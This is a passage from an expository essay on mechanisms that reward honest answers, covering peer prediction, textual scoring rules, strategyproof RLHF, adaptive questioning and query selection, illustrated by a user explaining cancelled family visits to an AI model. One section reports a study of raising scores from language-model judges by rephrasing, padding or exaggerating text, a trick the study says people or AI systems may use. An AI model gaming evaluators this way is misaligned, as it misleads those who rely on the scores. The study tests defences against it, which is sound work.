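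The designer of the mechanism also has to know the 0.8 and the 0.3 in advance. The designer can avoid this by having people judge many similar things and estimating the numbers from their reports, or by asking people how they think others will answer, as Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum does. Prelec introduced it in 2004 for subjective questions that have no checkable answer.

Each person gives an answer and also predicts what share of people will give each answer. The score for an answer is

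log₂(actual share / average predicted share),

where the average is a geometric mean. A second part of the score rewards accurate predictions. Suppose the question is "Have you ever blamed work for missing a visit you wanted to avoid?" If 30% say "yes" and the average prediction was 20%, everyone who said "yes" earns log₂(30/20) ≈ 0.58. If 70% say "no" and the average prediction was 80%, everyone who said "no" gets about −0.19. The method therefore rewards answers that are more common than people expected.

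This favours honesty because people treat their own experience as evidence about others. Someone who has made such an excuse will tend to think it more common than other people do. She should therefore expect "yes" to be more common than the average prediction, so her true answer has the better chance of being rewarded. The argument depends on the group being large and on everyone else being honest and drawing sensible conclusions from their own experience.

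Prelec's method could include Mara, since it doesn't require anyone else to know why she cancelled. It could compare her answer with those of thousands of other users who cancelled a visit. But her reason affects her expected score only if it changes what she believes about their reasons. If everybody already knew that half of all such cancellations were attempts to avoid someone, she would learn nothing about the others from her own case. She would expect both "work" and "avoiding him" to be exactly as common as predicted, so both would have an expected score of zero. The method would then give her no reward for honesty to offset the nuisance of reminders.

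The original peer prediction method would need someone with independent information about that Sunday. Her husband is a poor choice because much of what he knows comes from her. If she told him it was work, he will probably say "work", and she will match him best by telling the assistant the same thing. An assistant that rewarded her for agreeing with her family would therefore encourage her to repeat what she had told them, whether or not it was true.

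Comparing Mara's answers over time has the same weakness. The assistant could ask about the same Sunday a month later and reward her for giving the same answer. She would earn the reward by remembering her excuse, but lose it if she had thought again and come to a more honest view.

### From numbers to written answers

Economists developed most of these methods for numerical and multiple-choice answers, but people give reasons in sentences. Since 2024, researchers have used language models to extend the methods to text.

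Lu and colleagues applied peer prediction to written reviews of papers from a machine-learning conference and of restaurants on Yelp. They used a language model to estimate how much one review helps predict another review of the same paper or restaurant. Two shallow reviews can resemble each other just by repeating a paper's abstract, so a second version of the method rewards only what a review adds to the abstract. When the researchers replaced human conference reviews with ones by GPT-4, the average score fell, and it fell further with GPT-3.5. Both models are now old, so the result doesn't show that the method could tell a current model's review from a careful human one.

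Wu and Hartline adapted scoring rules to text, so they needed a reference to check the text against. They took students' reviews of other students' homework and compared them with an instructor's reviews of the same work. A language model first condenses the instructor's reviews of an assignment into a list of points, such as whether the first step of a proof is correct. It then classifies each student's review as agreeing with a point, disagreeing with it or not mentioning it, and a scoring rule is used to score the result against the instructor's view.

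Wu and Hartline tested this on 628 reviews from three university courses. The scores ranked students similarly to the instructor's marks for the reviews, and that ranking matched overall course grades better than the instructor's marks did. They also proved that an honest review earns the best expected score if the language model reads perfectly and a student either knows the truth about a point or knows nothing about it. Even if the model misreads, a student who hasn't looked at the homework can't expect a better score than they would get by writing "I don't know".

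Lu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Aligned Textual Scoring Rules*, also worked with student reviews of homework. They searched among proper rules for the one whose scores came closest to an instructor's marks or a language model's verdicts. Because they considered only proper rules, the one they chose encourages honesty, even though the marks and verdicts by themselves do not.

One of the older rules they compare theirs with shows how a score can make guessing pointless. Suppose a certain criticism applies to 20% of submissions. The rule gives these scores:

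| What the review says | The criticism applies | It doesn't apply |
|---|---|---|
| It applies | 1 | 0.375 |
| It doesn't apply | 0 | 0.625 |
| Nothing about it | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A student who, without reading, claims that the criticism applies can expect 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.375 = 0.5. One who denies it without reading can expect 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5. A student who stays silent also gets 0.5, so only a student who knows something about the homework can expect to do better by speaking.

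Xu and colleagues studied attempts by people or AI systems to raise a text's score without improving its content. They took texts from seven collections of reviews, summaries and answers to questions, and rephrased them, added empty sentences or made every claim more extreme. These changes significantly raised the scores in 18 to 26 of 30 tests when language models judged the texts against a reference, depending on the model, but in none of the 30 when the best new measure was used.

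The new measure splits the reference into separate statements and has a language model check which of them the text supports. It then does the same with statements from an unrelated reference and compares the results. Generic remarks tend to support both sets equally, so they score low. The idea comes from a theorem in information theory that rewriting a text can't increase the information it shares with a reference if the writer knows nothing more about that reference. The measure agreed less well with human ratings than the best language-model judges did. Xu and colleagues also note that they tested it against a fixed list of tricks, which doesn't show how well it would withstand someone who keeps looking for new ones.

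None of the four studies scored people's private motives. The texts they scored were about things like a proof, a restaurant or a news article, which another person could also examine or a reference text described. Even so, the results suggest that if an assistant has a language model rate how convincing Mara's explanation is, she can probably improve her rating just by writing better.

A more robust measure wouldn't help much, because the assistant has no independent account of Mara's motive to compare her answer with. It has only her calendar, which shows that her firm was closing its books. "I had to finish the accounts" would match the calendar well, and "I was dreading another argument" not at all. The theorem doesn't protect against this, because Mara knows what is in her calendar and can write an excuse to fit it.

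### When many people teach one system

Developers often train AI systems through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare pairs of outputs and the system learns to produce what they prefer. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when these people misreport their preferences to influence the result. They call a training method strategyproof if honest feedback is each person's best choice whatever the others report. This is the stronger version of incentive compatibility.

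Their simplest example has two people, who could be Mara and her husband training a shared assistant. Suppose Mara cares only about brevity and her husband only about warmth. One reply style scores 1/2 for brevity and 1/2 for warmth, and another scores 3/4 and 0. The assistant picks the style with the higher total value to the couple.

| Mara's feedback | Total for the balanced style | Total for the brief style | The assistant picks |
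|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 | 0.75 + 0 = 0.75 | balanced |
| Pretends to dislike warmth | 0 + 0.5 = 0.5 | 0.75 + 0 = 0.75 | brief |

Mara is indifferent to warmth, but by pretending to dislike it she raises her own benefit from 0.5 to 0.75 and lowers her husband's from 0.5 to 0.

The damage can be worse in a larger group. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that one strategic person among *k* can reduce the average benefit almost to zero under an existing method that aims to maximise it. In their worst case, the person claims to care intensely about a feature that matters to nobody, because the output he slightly prefers has that feature.

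Making the method strategyproof can also reduce the total benefit to the group. Without further assumptions, any strategyproof method can do *k* times worse than the best policy, where *k* is the number of people. The proof relies on Gibbard and Satterthwaite's theorem that a deterministic voting rule with at least three possible results must follow one fixed voter if nobody can manipulate it. Suppose ten people share a system, and that voter's favourite output is worth 1 to him and almost nothing to the others. His second choice is worth nearly 1 to him and is everyone else's favourite, worth 1 to each of them. A method that follows him produces a total benefit of about 1, while his second choice would produce nearly 10. This is a worst case, and a group with similar tastes would lose far less.

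Kleine Buening and colleagues propose a remedy based on medians. Suppose three people want an assistant to send 2, 5 and 9 reminders a month. The median is 5, and the person who wants 9 can't raise it by asking for 100, though doing so would raise the average from about 5 to about 36. Their method estimates what each person wants, takes the median for each feature and allows cautiously for errors in the estimates. It is only approximately strategyproof because those errors can still let people gain by misreporting, but the possible gain shrinks as each person provides more varied feedback. The guarantee also assumes that the system can adjust each feature independently. It wouldn't apply if, say, making replies warmer always made them longer.

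These results concern many people who share one system and report which outputs they prefer. They don't cover the reasons behind those preferences, or anyone's wish to look good. If Mara has an assistant to herself, *k* is 1 and the conflict between people disappears, because the assistant has only her preferences to follow.

Exaggeration is harder to prevent with two people than with a large group. The usual median of two numbers is their average, so if Mara wants to visit her father once a month and her husband thinks she should go three times, both have a reason to exaggerate. The assistant could remove that reason by always using the lower number. Her husband couldn't raise it by asking for more, and Mara would have no reason to ask for less than she wants. But the person who wants fewer visits would then always get their way.

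## When an answer changes the next question

When Mara says why she cancelled a visit, her assistant often asks a follow-up question. If she says "work", it may ask whether to keep the end of the month free. If she says "I didn't feel like going", it may ask what happened last time. This is adaptive questioning, in which each question depends on the earlier answers. Adaptive questioning gets more information from fewer questions, but people who know which question each answer leads to can steer the interview.

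The research on this problem comes from economics experiments, in which people choose between gambles and sums of money. None of it covers justifications.

### What adaptive questions save

You can find a number between 1 and 1,000 in about ten questions by asking whether it is above 500, then whether it is above 250 or 750, and so on. Chapman, Snowberg and colleagues (2018), in *Loss Attitudes in the U.S. Population*, describe a similar method for measuring preferences, called DOSE. It starts with a probability for each set of preferences a person might have, asks the question that should be most informative, updates the probabilities and repeats. The researchers tried it on data from 120 people who had each made 140 choices involving gambles. Twenty questions picked for each person captured most of the information in all 140. According to *Dynamically Optimized Sequential Experimentation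 (DOSE) for Estimating Economic Preference Parameters*, the method was about twice as accurate as established ones in simulations.

DOSE allows for mistakes, so one careless answer doesn't rule out a person's real preferences. Strategic answers are harder to correct for, because they are all biased towards getting the person the questions they want next.

### Betting against one's own beliefs

*Incentive Compatible Active Learning* (Echenique and Prasad, 2019) analyses what happens when people understand how the questions adapt. In one example, an experimenter wants to know how likely a participant thinks each of two events is. Suppose the events are rain and dry weather tomorrow, and the participant thinks dry weather is more likely. In the first round, she can spend her budget on a ticket that pays $1 if it stays dry or one that pays $1 if it rains, or split it between the two. She cares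 only about her average winnings, so she puts everything on one event.

If she bets on dry weather, the experimenter learns that she thinks it more likely than rain. To find out how much more likely, he raises the price of that bet in the second round. If she bets on rain, he raises the price of betting on rain instead.

| First bet | Second-round payout if dry | Second-round payout if it rains |
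|---|---|---|
| Dry | $0.75 | $1.50 |
| Rain | $1.50 | $0.75 |

A false bet on rain therefore doubles what she can win on dry weather in the next round. Let *d* be the probability she gives to dry weather and *r* the probability she gives to rain, and suppose *r* is at most half of *d*. If the experimenter pays for one of the two rounds at random, she can expect

honest first bet: ½(*d* + ¾*d*) = ⅞*d*

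false first bet: ½(*r* + 1½*d*) = ½*r* + ¾*d*.

The false bet is better whenever *r*/*d* is more than 1/4. Someone who thinks dry weather is 75% likely expects to earn 66 cents by betting honestly and 69 cents by betting falsely. At 85%, the honest bet is better (74 cents against 71), because the false bet costs her more in the first round than it gains her in the second. Echenique and Prasad keep *r*/*d* at or below 1/2 to simplify the calculation, but the false bet is also better from 1/2 up to even odds.

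After the participant at 75% makes a false bet on rain and then bets on dry weather, the experimenter concludes that she thinks rain is between one and two times as likely as dry weather. She actually thinks it is a third as likely.

If the experimenter pays only for the second round, the false bet costs her nothing, so she should always make it.

### Recovering the true value from a predictable delay

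The second example adapts the price list, which measures how much a gamble is worth to someone. Here the gamble is a coin toss that pays $1 or nothing. The experimenter offers the participant a sure sum instead, starting near zero, and raises it until she takes it or says she is indifferent. He then randomly picks one of the offers he made and gives her what she chose for it.

Suppose the coin toss is worth 50 cents to her. If she stops him at 50 cents, she gets something worth 50 cents whichever question he draws. If she waits until 60 cents, she gets the coin toss if he draws an earlier question, and 60 cents if he draws the last one. So she gains by waiting. But each further offer adds a question to the draw and makes him less likely to draw the last one, so waiting forever isn't necessarily best.

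Echenique and Prasad write her expected payoff from stopping at *x* dollars as

*p*(*x*)*x*^σ + (1 − *p*(*x*)) × ½,

where *p*(*x*) is the chance that the last question counts, *x*^σ is what the money is worth to her, and ½ is what the coin toss is worth on the same scale. A lower σ means that she dislikes risk more. To see how large the delay can be, suppose that *p*(*x*) = 1 − *x*, so that the last question has a 40% chance of counting if she stops at 60 cents.

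| What the coin toss is really worth to her | Where it pays her to stop |
|---|---|
| 25 cents | 59 cents |
| 40 cents | 69 cents |
| 50 cents | 75 cents |

All three figures are too high, but people who value the coin toss more also stop later. An experimenter who knows this pattern can use the table to work out a person's true value from where they stop. Someone who stops at 69 cents values the toss at 40 cents.

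The correction works only if people manipulate the experiment as expected. If someone honestly says she values the coin toss at 59 cents, the experimenter will put her value at 25 cents. *Belief elicitation in the presence of naïve respondents* notes that researchers usually assess such procedures by assuming that everyone responds optimally to the incentives, although real groups may include people who don't.

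Echenique and Prasad also prove that, under their assumptions, when offers rise in fixed steps, a person whose true value is one of the sums offered will overstate it by exactly one step, and the experimenter can place anyone's true value within a range two steps wide. They call these assumptions relatively benign, but one is demanding. The chance of receiving the sure sum has to fall steeply with each offer, in their proof by a factor of more than twice the number of offers. With ten offers, the chance would be below 1 in 400 by the third. The participant would then nearly always get the gamble, and would have little reason to think hard about where to stop.

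Experimenters usually draw one of the questions at random, which isn't nearly steep enough to meet this condition. Suppose the coin toss is for $10 and the offers rise from $1 to $10. If their preferences have the form above, someone who values the toss at $5 and someone who values it at $3 both do best by holding out until $10. They give the same answer, so no correction can separate them.

### Faster search, with payment for the result

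A binary search, which starts in the middle and halves the range with each answer, is faster than raising the offer one step at a time, but it is easier to manipulate if any of the questions can count. Suppose the possible offers are $1 to $7 and a participant values the gamble at $3. If she is honest, the experimenter offers $4, which she takes, then $2, which she refuses, and then $3, which she takes. The average value of the three outcomes to her is (4 + 3 + 3) / 3 ≈ $3.33. If she acts as though the gamble were worth $5, she refuses $4 and then takes offers of $6 and $5. Her average rises to (3 + 6 + 5) / 3 ≈ $4.67.

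Echenique and Prasad's remedy is to base her payment only on the sure sum where the search ends. The experimenter gives her that sum with a probability fixed in advance for it, and otherwise gives her the gamble. She can't profit from the $6 offer, because only the final sum counts. She has the same incentive as in the slow version, so she should still overstate by about a step, and the experimenter can still allow for it. They call this incentive compatible in their summary, but the answers are predictable rather than strictly truthful.

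With 1,000 possible sums, the slow search could take 1,000 questions and the binary search about ten. In general, the number of questions needed to bring the error below ε grows in proportion to 1/ε for the slow search and to log(1/ε) for the binary search.

Paying only at the end made matters worse in the weather example, because people could use a false first bet to get a better second bet without losing any money. Paying only at the end works for the price list because a higher final sum comes with a smaller chance of receiving it. So the payment rule has to make people lose as much as they gain when they steer towards a better last question.

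### The price of truthfulness in general

Echenique and Prasad also describe a method that works for many kinds of preference. The experimenter finds the outcome that would best suit each type of person, then goes through these outcomes one by one, asking the participant to compare each with her favourite so far. She receives the final favourite, so lying can only leave her with something she likes less.

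This method is slow because it has to go through so many outcomes. If people differ in five respects, with ten levels of each, there are 100,000 outcomes, and every further respect multiplies the number by ten. Echenique and Prasad don't prove that nothing faster could work, but they see no clear way to improve on this method without assuming more about the preferences involved.

They do much better with beliefs about events. A quick method would run a binary search on each event in turn, asking, for example, whether the participant prefers $1 if it rains or a sure 60 cents. For *n* events, the number of questions grows as *n* log(*n*/ε). But if the experimenter pays for the last question, the participant should pretend to be almost certain of whichever event comes last, because he will then offer her a large sure sum. This is her best strategy whatever she believes, so he cannot correct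 her answers to recover her beliefs.

Their solution uses a scoring rule, the spherical rule, to design the questions. Each possible belief gets its own set of rewards. If the belief gives event *i* the probability α*i*, the reward when *i* happens is

α*i* / √(α₁² + α₂² + … + α*n*²).

For a belief that rain and dry weather are equally likely, this gives 71 cents either way. For a belief that rain is 90% likely, it gives 99 cents if it rains and 11 cents if it doesn't. Someone who thinks rain is 75% likely expects 77 cents from the second pair of rewards, so she prefers it to the first. Her choice shows that she puts the chance of rain above about 68%, without her having to state a probability.

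The interview then runs as follows:

1. The experimenter starts with every possible belief.
2. He draws a random dividing line through the beliefs that remain, and offers the participant a choice between the rewards for one belief on each side.
3. Her choice eliminates the beliefs on the other side of the line.
4. After enough rounds, he waits to see which event happens and pays according to her last choice.

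A person's own belief has the best rewards for her. By the end of an honest interview, only beliefs very close to hers remain, so both rewards on offer are nearly as good as any she could get. A false answer would steer her towards rewards that suit somebody else. The number of questions grows as

*n*^(3/2) log *n* × max(log(*n*/ε), log(1/τ)),

where τ is the largest gain from lying that the experimenter will tolerate. For a fixed τ and small errors, this grows faster than the quick method by a factor of √*n* log *n*, far less than the cost of going through every possible belief.

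A newer paper, *Identifiable Preference Types and Optimal Menu-Choice Experiments* (2026), examines when a reward can make honest answers the respondent's best choice without asking for more information than the researcher wants. For a survey about which products someone finds acceptable, only two requests work under some natural requirements. The researcher can ask for her favourite product, if any is acceptable, or for all the acceptable ones. Asking for three acceptable ones doesn't work, though it might be convenient for an assistant that suggests restaurants.

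### Whether people actually steer

The evidence so far suggests that few people manipulate adaptive experiments, but it comes from settings where manipulation is hard. In *I Choose For You*, Agranov, Echenique and Saito (2026) used people's answers to some questions about risk and delay to set the sums in later questions. In a paper he co-wrote in 2019, Echenique had assumed that participants would understand the design. In the 2026 paper, he and his co-authors argue that participants were very unlikely to notice the link, because the questions came in several versions and in random order, and arithmetic disguised the sums. They add that the preferences they measured resemble those in other studies. This makes widespread manipulation less likely, but a modest amount could go unnoticed in the overall pattern.

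Agranov and colleagues add that studies of two other adaptive methods, one of them DOSE, found that gaming was quite rare. Their own experiment lasted about 25 minutes, but Mara will talk to her assistant for years, and she can see that "I didn't feel like going" always leads to questions about her father.

People also misreport when honesty would serve them best. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson reviewed experimental tests of procedures that should reward truthfulness and concluded that the most popular ways of eliciting beliefs don't do so in practice. Drichoutis, Palma and Feldman (2024), in *Incentives and Payment Mechanisms in Preference Elicitation*, describe earlier research on payment rules as dominated by theory.

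### Dull reasons and appealing ones

Mara can influence what her assistant asks next in two ways. She can give a dull reason, such as "the accounts, as usual", which leaves it little to ask about, or an appealing one, such as "Dad had a cold and needed rest", which leads to easy questions about whether to send him soup. Either is a gamed reason if she would have answered differently knowing there would be no follow-up.

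Leaving a question unanswered can also affect which questions come next. *Dynamic Question Design for Efficient Estimation of Aggregate Human Preferences* (2026) presents a method that multiplies the information each question is expected to provide by the chance of getting any answer. It estimates that chance from how often people have answered questions with the same number of options. This avoids wasting questions, but it also means that when people skip questions with many options, such questions become less likely to come up again.

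Echenique and Prasad's remedies don't transfer easily to this kind of conversation. In their experiments, questions matter only for the money they can bring, so the experimenter can remove the reward for steering by changing what he pays for. The assistant pays Mara nothing, and she wants to avoid the question itself. Even if the assistant promised to act only on her final answer, she would still have to talk about the quarrel before giving it.

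Free text gives her more control than a choice between two options. In a binary search, each answer rules out half of the range, whereas a sentence such as "It was work, and Dad was fine about it" can keep the assistant from asking about her motive, her father's feelings and a new date. The assistant also can't go through every possible reason, because there is no complete list.

Recovering the truth from a distorted answer is harder still. It can be done with price lists because everyone moves in the same direction along one scale. But when people who dreaded a visit say "work", the assistant can't tell them apart from people who did have to work, because they say "work" too. It could translate the answers back if everyone who had to work said "the trains" instead, but they have no reason to change their answer.

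The assistant also doesn't know how Mara thinks it chooses its questions. Economists tell participants how an experiment works, which makes strategic behaviour easier to predict. Mara and her husband have to guess how the assistant chooses, and they may guess differently. Explaining the rule to both of them would make their answers easier to interpret, but it would also show them how to influence which questions it asks next.

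A more promising approach is to stop the answer from determining the question. Agranov and colleagues describe how Johnson and colleagues (2021) do this in paid experiments. The researchers define all the possible questions in advance but ask only some of them. They draw the question that determines payment from the full set, and if they haven't asked it yet, they ask it then. A participant's earlier answers therefore can't change which question determines payment.

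For Mara, the equivalent would be a fixed pair of follow-ups after every cancellation, such as "Would you like a new date?" and "Would anything make the next visit easier?" The assistant would ask them whether she said "work" or "I didn't feel like going", so she couldn't avoid them by choosing a different reason. With four likely reasons and three tailored follow-ups for each, an adaptive interview takes four questions, including the first, while asking every follow-up would take 13. Two general follow-ups are quicker than either, but they are less precise and will sometimes miss what matters in her case.

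The assistant could still adapt its questions where Mara has nothing to avoid, for example by asking about trains only if she plans to travel by train. And if she can end any conversation without consequences by saying "that's enough", she won't need to give a dull reason to get out of it.

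## Choosing which actions to ask about when some answers will be motivated

In one week Mara may cancel a visit to her father, move a dentist appointment and order a takeaway. She won't put up with questions about all three, so the assistant has to choose which to ask about. The usual approach to this choice, called query selection, is to ask about whichever action should teach the assistant most. But how much it learns depends on how candidly Mara answers, and she will probably be least candid about her father.

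### What a question is worth

Researchers measure uncertainty in bits. If one explanation has probability *p* and the only alternative has probability 1 − *p*, the uncertainty, or entropy, is

*H*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*).

Entropy measures uncertainty about which explanation is true. With two possible explanations, it is 1 bit when they are equally likely, 0.47 bits when the odds are 90/10, and zero when one is certain. A question's information gain is the entropy before the answer minus the average entropy after it, with each possible answer weighted by its probability.

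The assistant starts by assigning a 50% probability each to work pressure (W) and avoidance (A), so it has 1 bit of uncertainty. Suppose it asks about the cancelled visit and Mara answers honestly, saying "work" 90% of the time if W is true and 20% of the time if A is true.

- It hears "work" with probability 0.45 + 0.10 = 0.55. W rises to 0.45 / 0.55 = 0.82, which leaves 0.68 bits.
- It hears something else with probability 0.45. W falls to 0.05 / 0.45 = 0.11, which leaves 0.50 bits.
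- On average, 0.55 × 0.68 + 0.45 × 0.50 = 0.60 bits remain.
- The information gain is 1 − 0.60 = 0.40 bits.

Now suppose that her wish to look good raises the 20% to 70%.

- It hears "work" with probability 0.45 + 0.35 = 0.80. W rises only to 0.45 / 0.80 = 0.56, which leaves 0.989 bits.
- It hears something else with probability 0.20. W falls to 0.05 / 0.20 = 0.25, which leaves 0.811 bits.
- On average, 0.80 × 0.989 + 0.20 × 0.811 = 0.953 bits remain.
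- The information gain is about 0.05 bits.

The assistant could instead ask Mara why she moved her dentist appointment. If work was heavy enough to keep her from her father, it probably disrupted her other plans that week too. Suppose she answers "work" 80% of the time under W and 40% under A. She has nothing to hide about the appointment, so these rates stay the same even when she wants to look good.

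- It hears "work" with probability 0.40 + 0.20 = 0.60. W rises to 0.40 / 0.60 = 0.67, which leaves 0.9183 bits.
- It hears something else with probability 0.40. W falls to 0.10 / 0.40 = 0.25, which leaves 0.8113 bits.
- On average, 0.60 × 0.9183 + 0.40 × 0.8113 = 0.8755 bits remain.
- The information gain is about 0.12 bits.

The last column of the table shows how often the assistant would be right if it then acted on the more likely explanation. Without asking, it would be right half the time.

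| Question | W after "work" | W after another answer | Information gain | Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visit, honest answer | 0.82 | 0.11 | 0.40 bits | 85% |
| Visit, answer meant to look good | 0.56 | 0.25 | 0.05 bits | 60% |
| Dentist | 0.67 | 0.25 | 0.12 bits | 70% |

So it is better to ask about the visit if Mara is honest and about the dentist if she isn't. An assistant that wrongly assumes she is honest picks the weaker question and then puts W at 0.82 when the answer supports only 0.56.

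The visit question ranks above the dentist question until about 54% of people avoiding a visit would say "work". Suspecting that the share is higher than that isn't enough to change the ranking. If the assistant thinks 20% and 70% are equally likely, it should use the average, 45%. The visit question then provides 0.18 bits, still more than the dentist question.

*Dynamic Question Design for Efficient Estimation of Aggregate Human Preferences* gives an equivalent formula for information gain that makes the loss easier to understand. Information gain is the uncertainty about the person's answer minus the uncertainty that would remain if the assistant knew the true reason. When most people say "work" whatever the truth is, the assistant can nearly predict the answer, so it learns little by asking.

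### Modelling how people answer

To make this comparison in general, the assistant needs a model of how Mara produces an answer. The answer depends on her true reason, on how sensitive the act is, and on what she believes the assistant will do with what she says. One simple version mixes honest and edited answers:

P(answer) = (1 − *m*) × P(answer if honest) + *m* × P(answer if edited).

Here *m* is the chance that an avoider edits her answer. If everyone who edits says "work", *m* must be 0.625 to raise the share of avoiders who say it from 20% to 70%, because 0.375 × 0.2 + 0.625 = 0.7. People who really stayed away because of work have little reason to edit, so the share of them who say "work" stays at 90%.

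The mixture comes from research on personality tests. In *Modeling Faking in the Multidimensional Forced-Choice Format*, Frick (2021) sets the chance that a person fakes an item at Φ(θ + α), where θ is the person's tendency to fake and α is how easy the item is to fake. Φ turns any number into a probability, with 0 becoming 50% and larger numbers giving higher probabilities. An assistant could add a third term for how the person believes the answer will be used.

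Suppose Mara's general tendency is −1, the visit's sensitivity adds 1.32, and the dentist subtracts 1. If she believes that an answer won't affect her schedule, that subtracts another 1.

| Act | Believed use | Sum | Chance of editing | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visit | affects her schedule | 0.32 | 63% | 0.05 bits |
| Visit | no effect | −0.68 | 25% | 0.21 bits |
| Dentist | affects her schedule | −2 | 2% | 0.12 bits |

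The assistant can then choose both which act to ask about and the conditions under which it asks. With these invented figures, the assistant gains more from making a promise that Mara believes than from switching to a safer topic. However, the promise prevents it from using her answer to plan visits.

Other models of the answerer treat people as careless or inattentive. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical overview, each person who compares outputs can have their own rationality parameter, so the value of a question depends on who answers it. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) describes a robot that picks questions by information gain, on the assumption that people ignore certain features when they answer. When a feature's weight is zero, the predicted choice is the same as if the feature didn't exist.

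If the assistant treats motivated answers as careless ones, it can trust flattering answers too much and unflattering ones too little. Suppose it assumed that 62.5% of all answers, from busy people and avoiders alike, were random, with equal chances of "work" and something else. It would expect "work" 65% of the time under W and 39% under A. After "work", it would give W a probability of 0.63, when the correct value is 0.56. After "I didn't feel like going", it would give A a probability of 0.64, when the correct value is 0.75. An admission keeps most of its value as evidence even when many people edit their reasons, because few would make one falsely.

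### Tests of the nearest published methods

No published method for choosing questions seems to account for motivated reasons. The closest work is on personality tests, where job applicants try to look good, so its evidence is about how people describe themselves rather than the reasons they give for their actions.

Frick tested the mixture model on existing data from 1,244 people. They had ranked statements about themselves in 20 sets of three, first honestly and then as if applying for a Master's programme in psychology. In one version of the test, the statements within each set had similar ratings for social desirability. In the other, seven of the sets contained one statement that sounded clearly better than the other two. The model's estimates showed that all seven were easier to fake than their matched counterparts, as expected if the model works.

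Even in the matched version, however, people who were faking largely agreed that "I like to talk to strangers" should come first in its set. The model predicted that nearly everyone would fake on every set, but the researchers had told participants to fake and had described what the university wanted. Frick cites estimates that about a quarter of people fake in real high-stakes tests. If avoiders edited their answers at that rate, asking Mara about the visit would still be better than asking about the dentist.

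Frick's model needs both honest and faked answers from the same people, and it is currently meant to improve tests rather than correct anyone's scores. An assistant would rarely have honest answers about a sensitive act.

Lin, Brown and Williams (2022), in *Multidimensional Forced-Choice CAT With Dominance Items*, built a selector designed to avoid faking. At each step it lists every pair of remaining adjectives, discards pairs whose adjectives differ too much in desirability, and picks the pair that should most reduce the error in its estimate of the person's traits. The person then says which adjective fits them better. The researchers compared this adaptive test with a fixed test designed for the average person. They also compared a strict limit on desirability differences with one twice as wide. Their analysis covers 1,150 people who had come to a website to practise for job assessments.

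Choosing questions adaptively made the scores slightly more precise. On the emotionality scale, where the gain was clear, the typical error fell from 0.524 to 0.517 under the strict limit and from 0.516 to 0.502 under the lenient one. Adaptive selection gave no notable advantage in short tests. People with unusual personalities benefited more, since a fixed test suits them worst. Each person saw 240 of the 279 adjectives in the bank, which left the selector little choice towards the end.

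The strict limit reduced precision and had no visible benefit. Scores were no more flattering under the lenient limit, and in the adaptive version they were slightly less so. Both limits may simply have been strict enough for a practice test. Lin and colleagues used people's average self-ratings on each adjective as a stand-in for its desirability, and had no independent record of what the participants were like.

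An assistant could borrow the idea by offering Mara two reasons that sound equally respectable, such as "I had too much on" and "I needed a quiet day". The second is easier to admit than dread but reveals less. Offering reasons could also suggest one she hadn't thought of. Lin and colleagues' selector also needed many more questions than she would answer.

*The Active and Noise-Tolerant Strategic Perceptron* (2025) is a theoretical study of a program that sorts people into two classes while they manipulate the features it uses. Choosing which cases to get labels for gives better guarantees than learning passively from whatever cases turn up. The paper describes this combination of active learning and strategic behaviour as relatively new. Mara's case is harder because the label the assistant needs is her reason, and she supplies it herself.

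### Why answers alone can't reveal the distortion

The assistant could try to learn from many users' answers how often people edit their reasons, but those answers fit more than one explanation. If 80% of people who cancel a family visit say "work", most of them may have cancelled because of work, or many may have said so in place of another reason.

| | Many avoid and hide it | Few avoid, and all are honest |
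|---|---|---|
| Really kept away by work | 50% | 86% |
| Avoiders who say "work" | 70% | 20% |
| Everyone who says "work" | 80% | 80% |
| "Work" is true | 56% | 96% |

A million more answers would only confirm the 80%. To find out whether people value the visits less than they claim (the left-hand account) or mean what they say (the right-hand account), the assistant needs a different kind of evidence.

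Later behaviour can help distinguish the two accounts. Suppose people kept away by work go on the next quiet Sunday 90% of the time, and avoiders go 30% of the time. Then 64% of those who said "work" would go if the left-hand account is right, and 88% would go if the right-hand account is right. Mara may have no quiet Sundays, but other users will.

Another approach is for the assistant to tell a random half of willing users that their answers won't affect their schedules, and to keep that promise. If everyone in that half believed it and answered honestly, the share saying "work" would drop to 55% under the left-hand account and stay at 80% under the right-hand one. Real users might not believe it, and some would stick to an old excuse from habit, so the drop would understate the distortion. The comparison would also miss everyone who sincerely believes their own excuse.

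Asking about less sensitive actions can give the assistant a baseline. If Mara blames work for rescheduling dentist appointments, haircuts and deliveries whether or not she is busy, then blaming work is partly a habit of speech, and the assistant should expect her to do it when she talks about her father too. The assistant can't tell from this baseline how much more she edits her reasons when the subject is painful.

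Checking her answers against each other is less useful than it seems. *The entropy of lies* (2018) analyses a game of twenty questions in which the answerer may lie a limited number of times. Suppose the hidden number is 300 out of 1,000 and the answerer falsely says that it is above 500. The questioner asks about 750, 625, 563 and so on, and the true answer is "below" every time. Five such answers in a row would have only a 1 in 32 chance of occurring, so the questioner becomes suspicious and goes back to the earlier answer.

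In the game, the questioner can detect a lie because the later answers are mostly true and concern the same number, though finding out where the lies were takes extra questions. Mara, however, can say "work" about every cancelled visit, and her answers will agree perfectly, so comparing them would not reveal a lie.

### Checking one claim out of several

People can rarely prove a motive, but they can often prove facts that support it. Glazer and Rubinstein (2004), in *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion*, study a listener who can check only one of the facts behind a request. The speaker wants a "yes" whatever the facts are, while the listener wants to say "yes" only when the request is justified. The listener commits to a rule beforehand, and the speaker knows the rule.

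Suppose Mara asks the assistant to treat weekends when she closes the books as too full for visits. The assistant should agree if her work on Saturday and Sunday adds up to at least one full day. Each day's work is equally likely to be any amount from none to a full day. She lets the assistant open the records for only one of the two days.

If it always opens Saturday's records and agrees when they show at least half a day of work, it will be wrong a quarter of the time. In half of these errors, it agrees even though Sunday's work is too light to bring the total up to a full day. In the other half, it doesn't agree even though Sunday's work is heavy enough to make up for Saturday's shortfall.

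It does better by letting Mara choose the day and agreeing if that day was at least two-thirds full. Three kinds of error remain:

- Both days fall short of two-thirds, but together they make a full day.
- Saturday passes, but the total is less than a full day.
- Sunday passes, but the total is less than a full day.

Each has a probability of 1/18, so the total is 1/6. Glazer and Rubinstein prove that no rule can do better in this example. Mara's choice helps because she will point to the busier day, and the higher threshold accounts for her having picked it.

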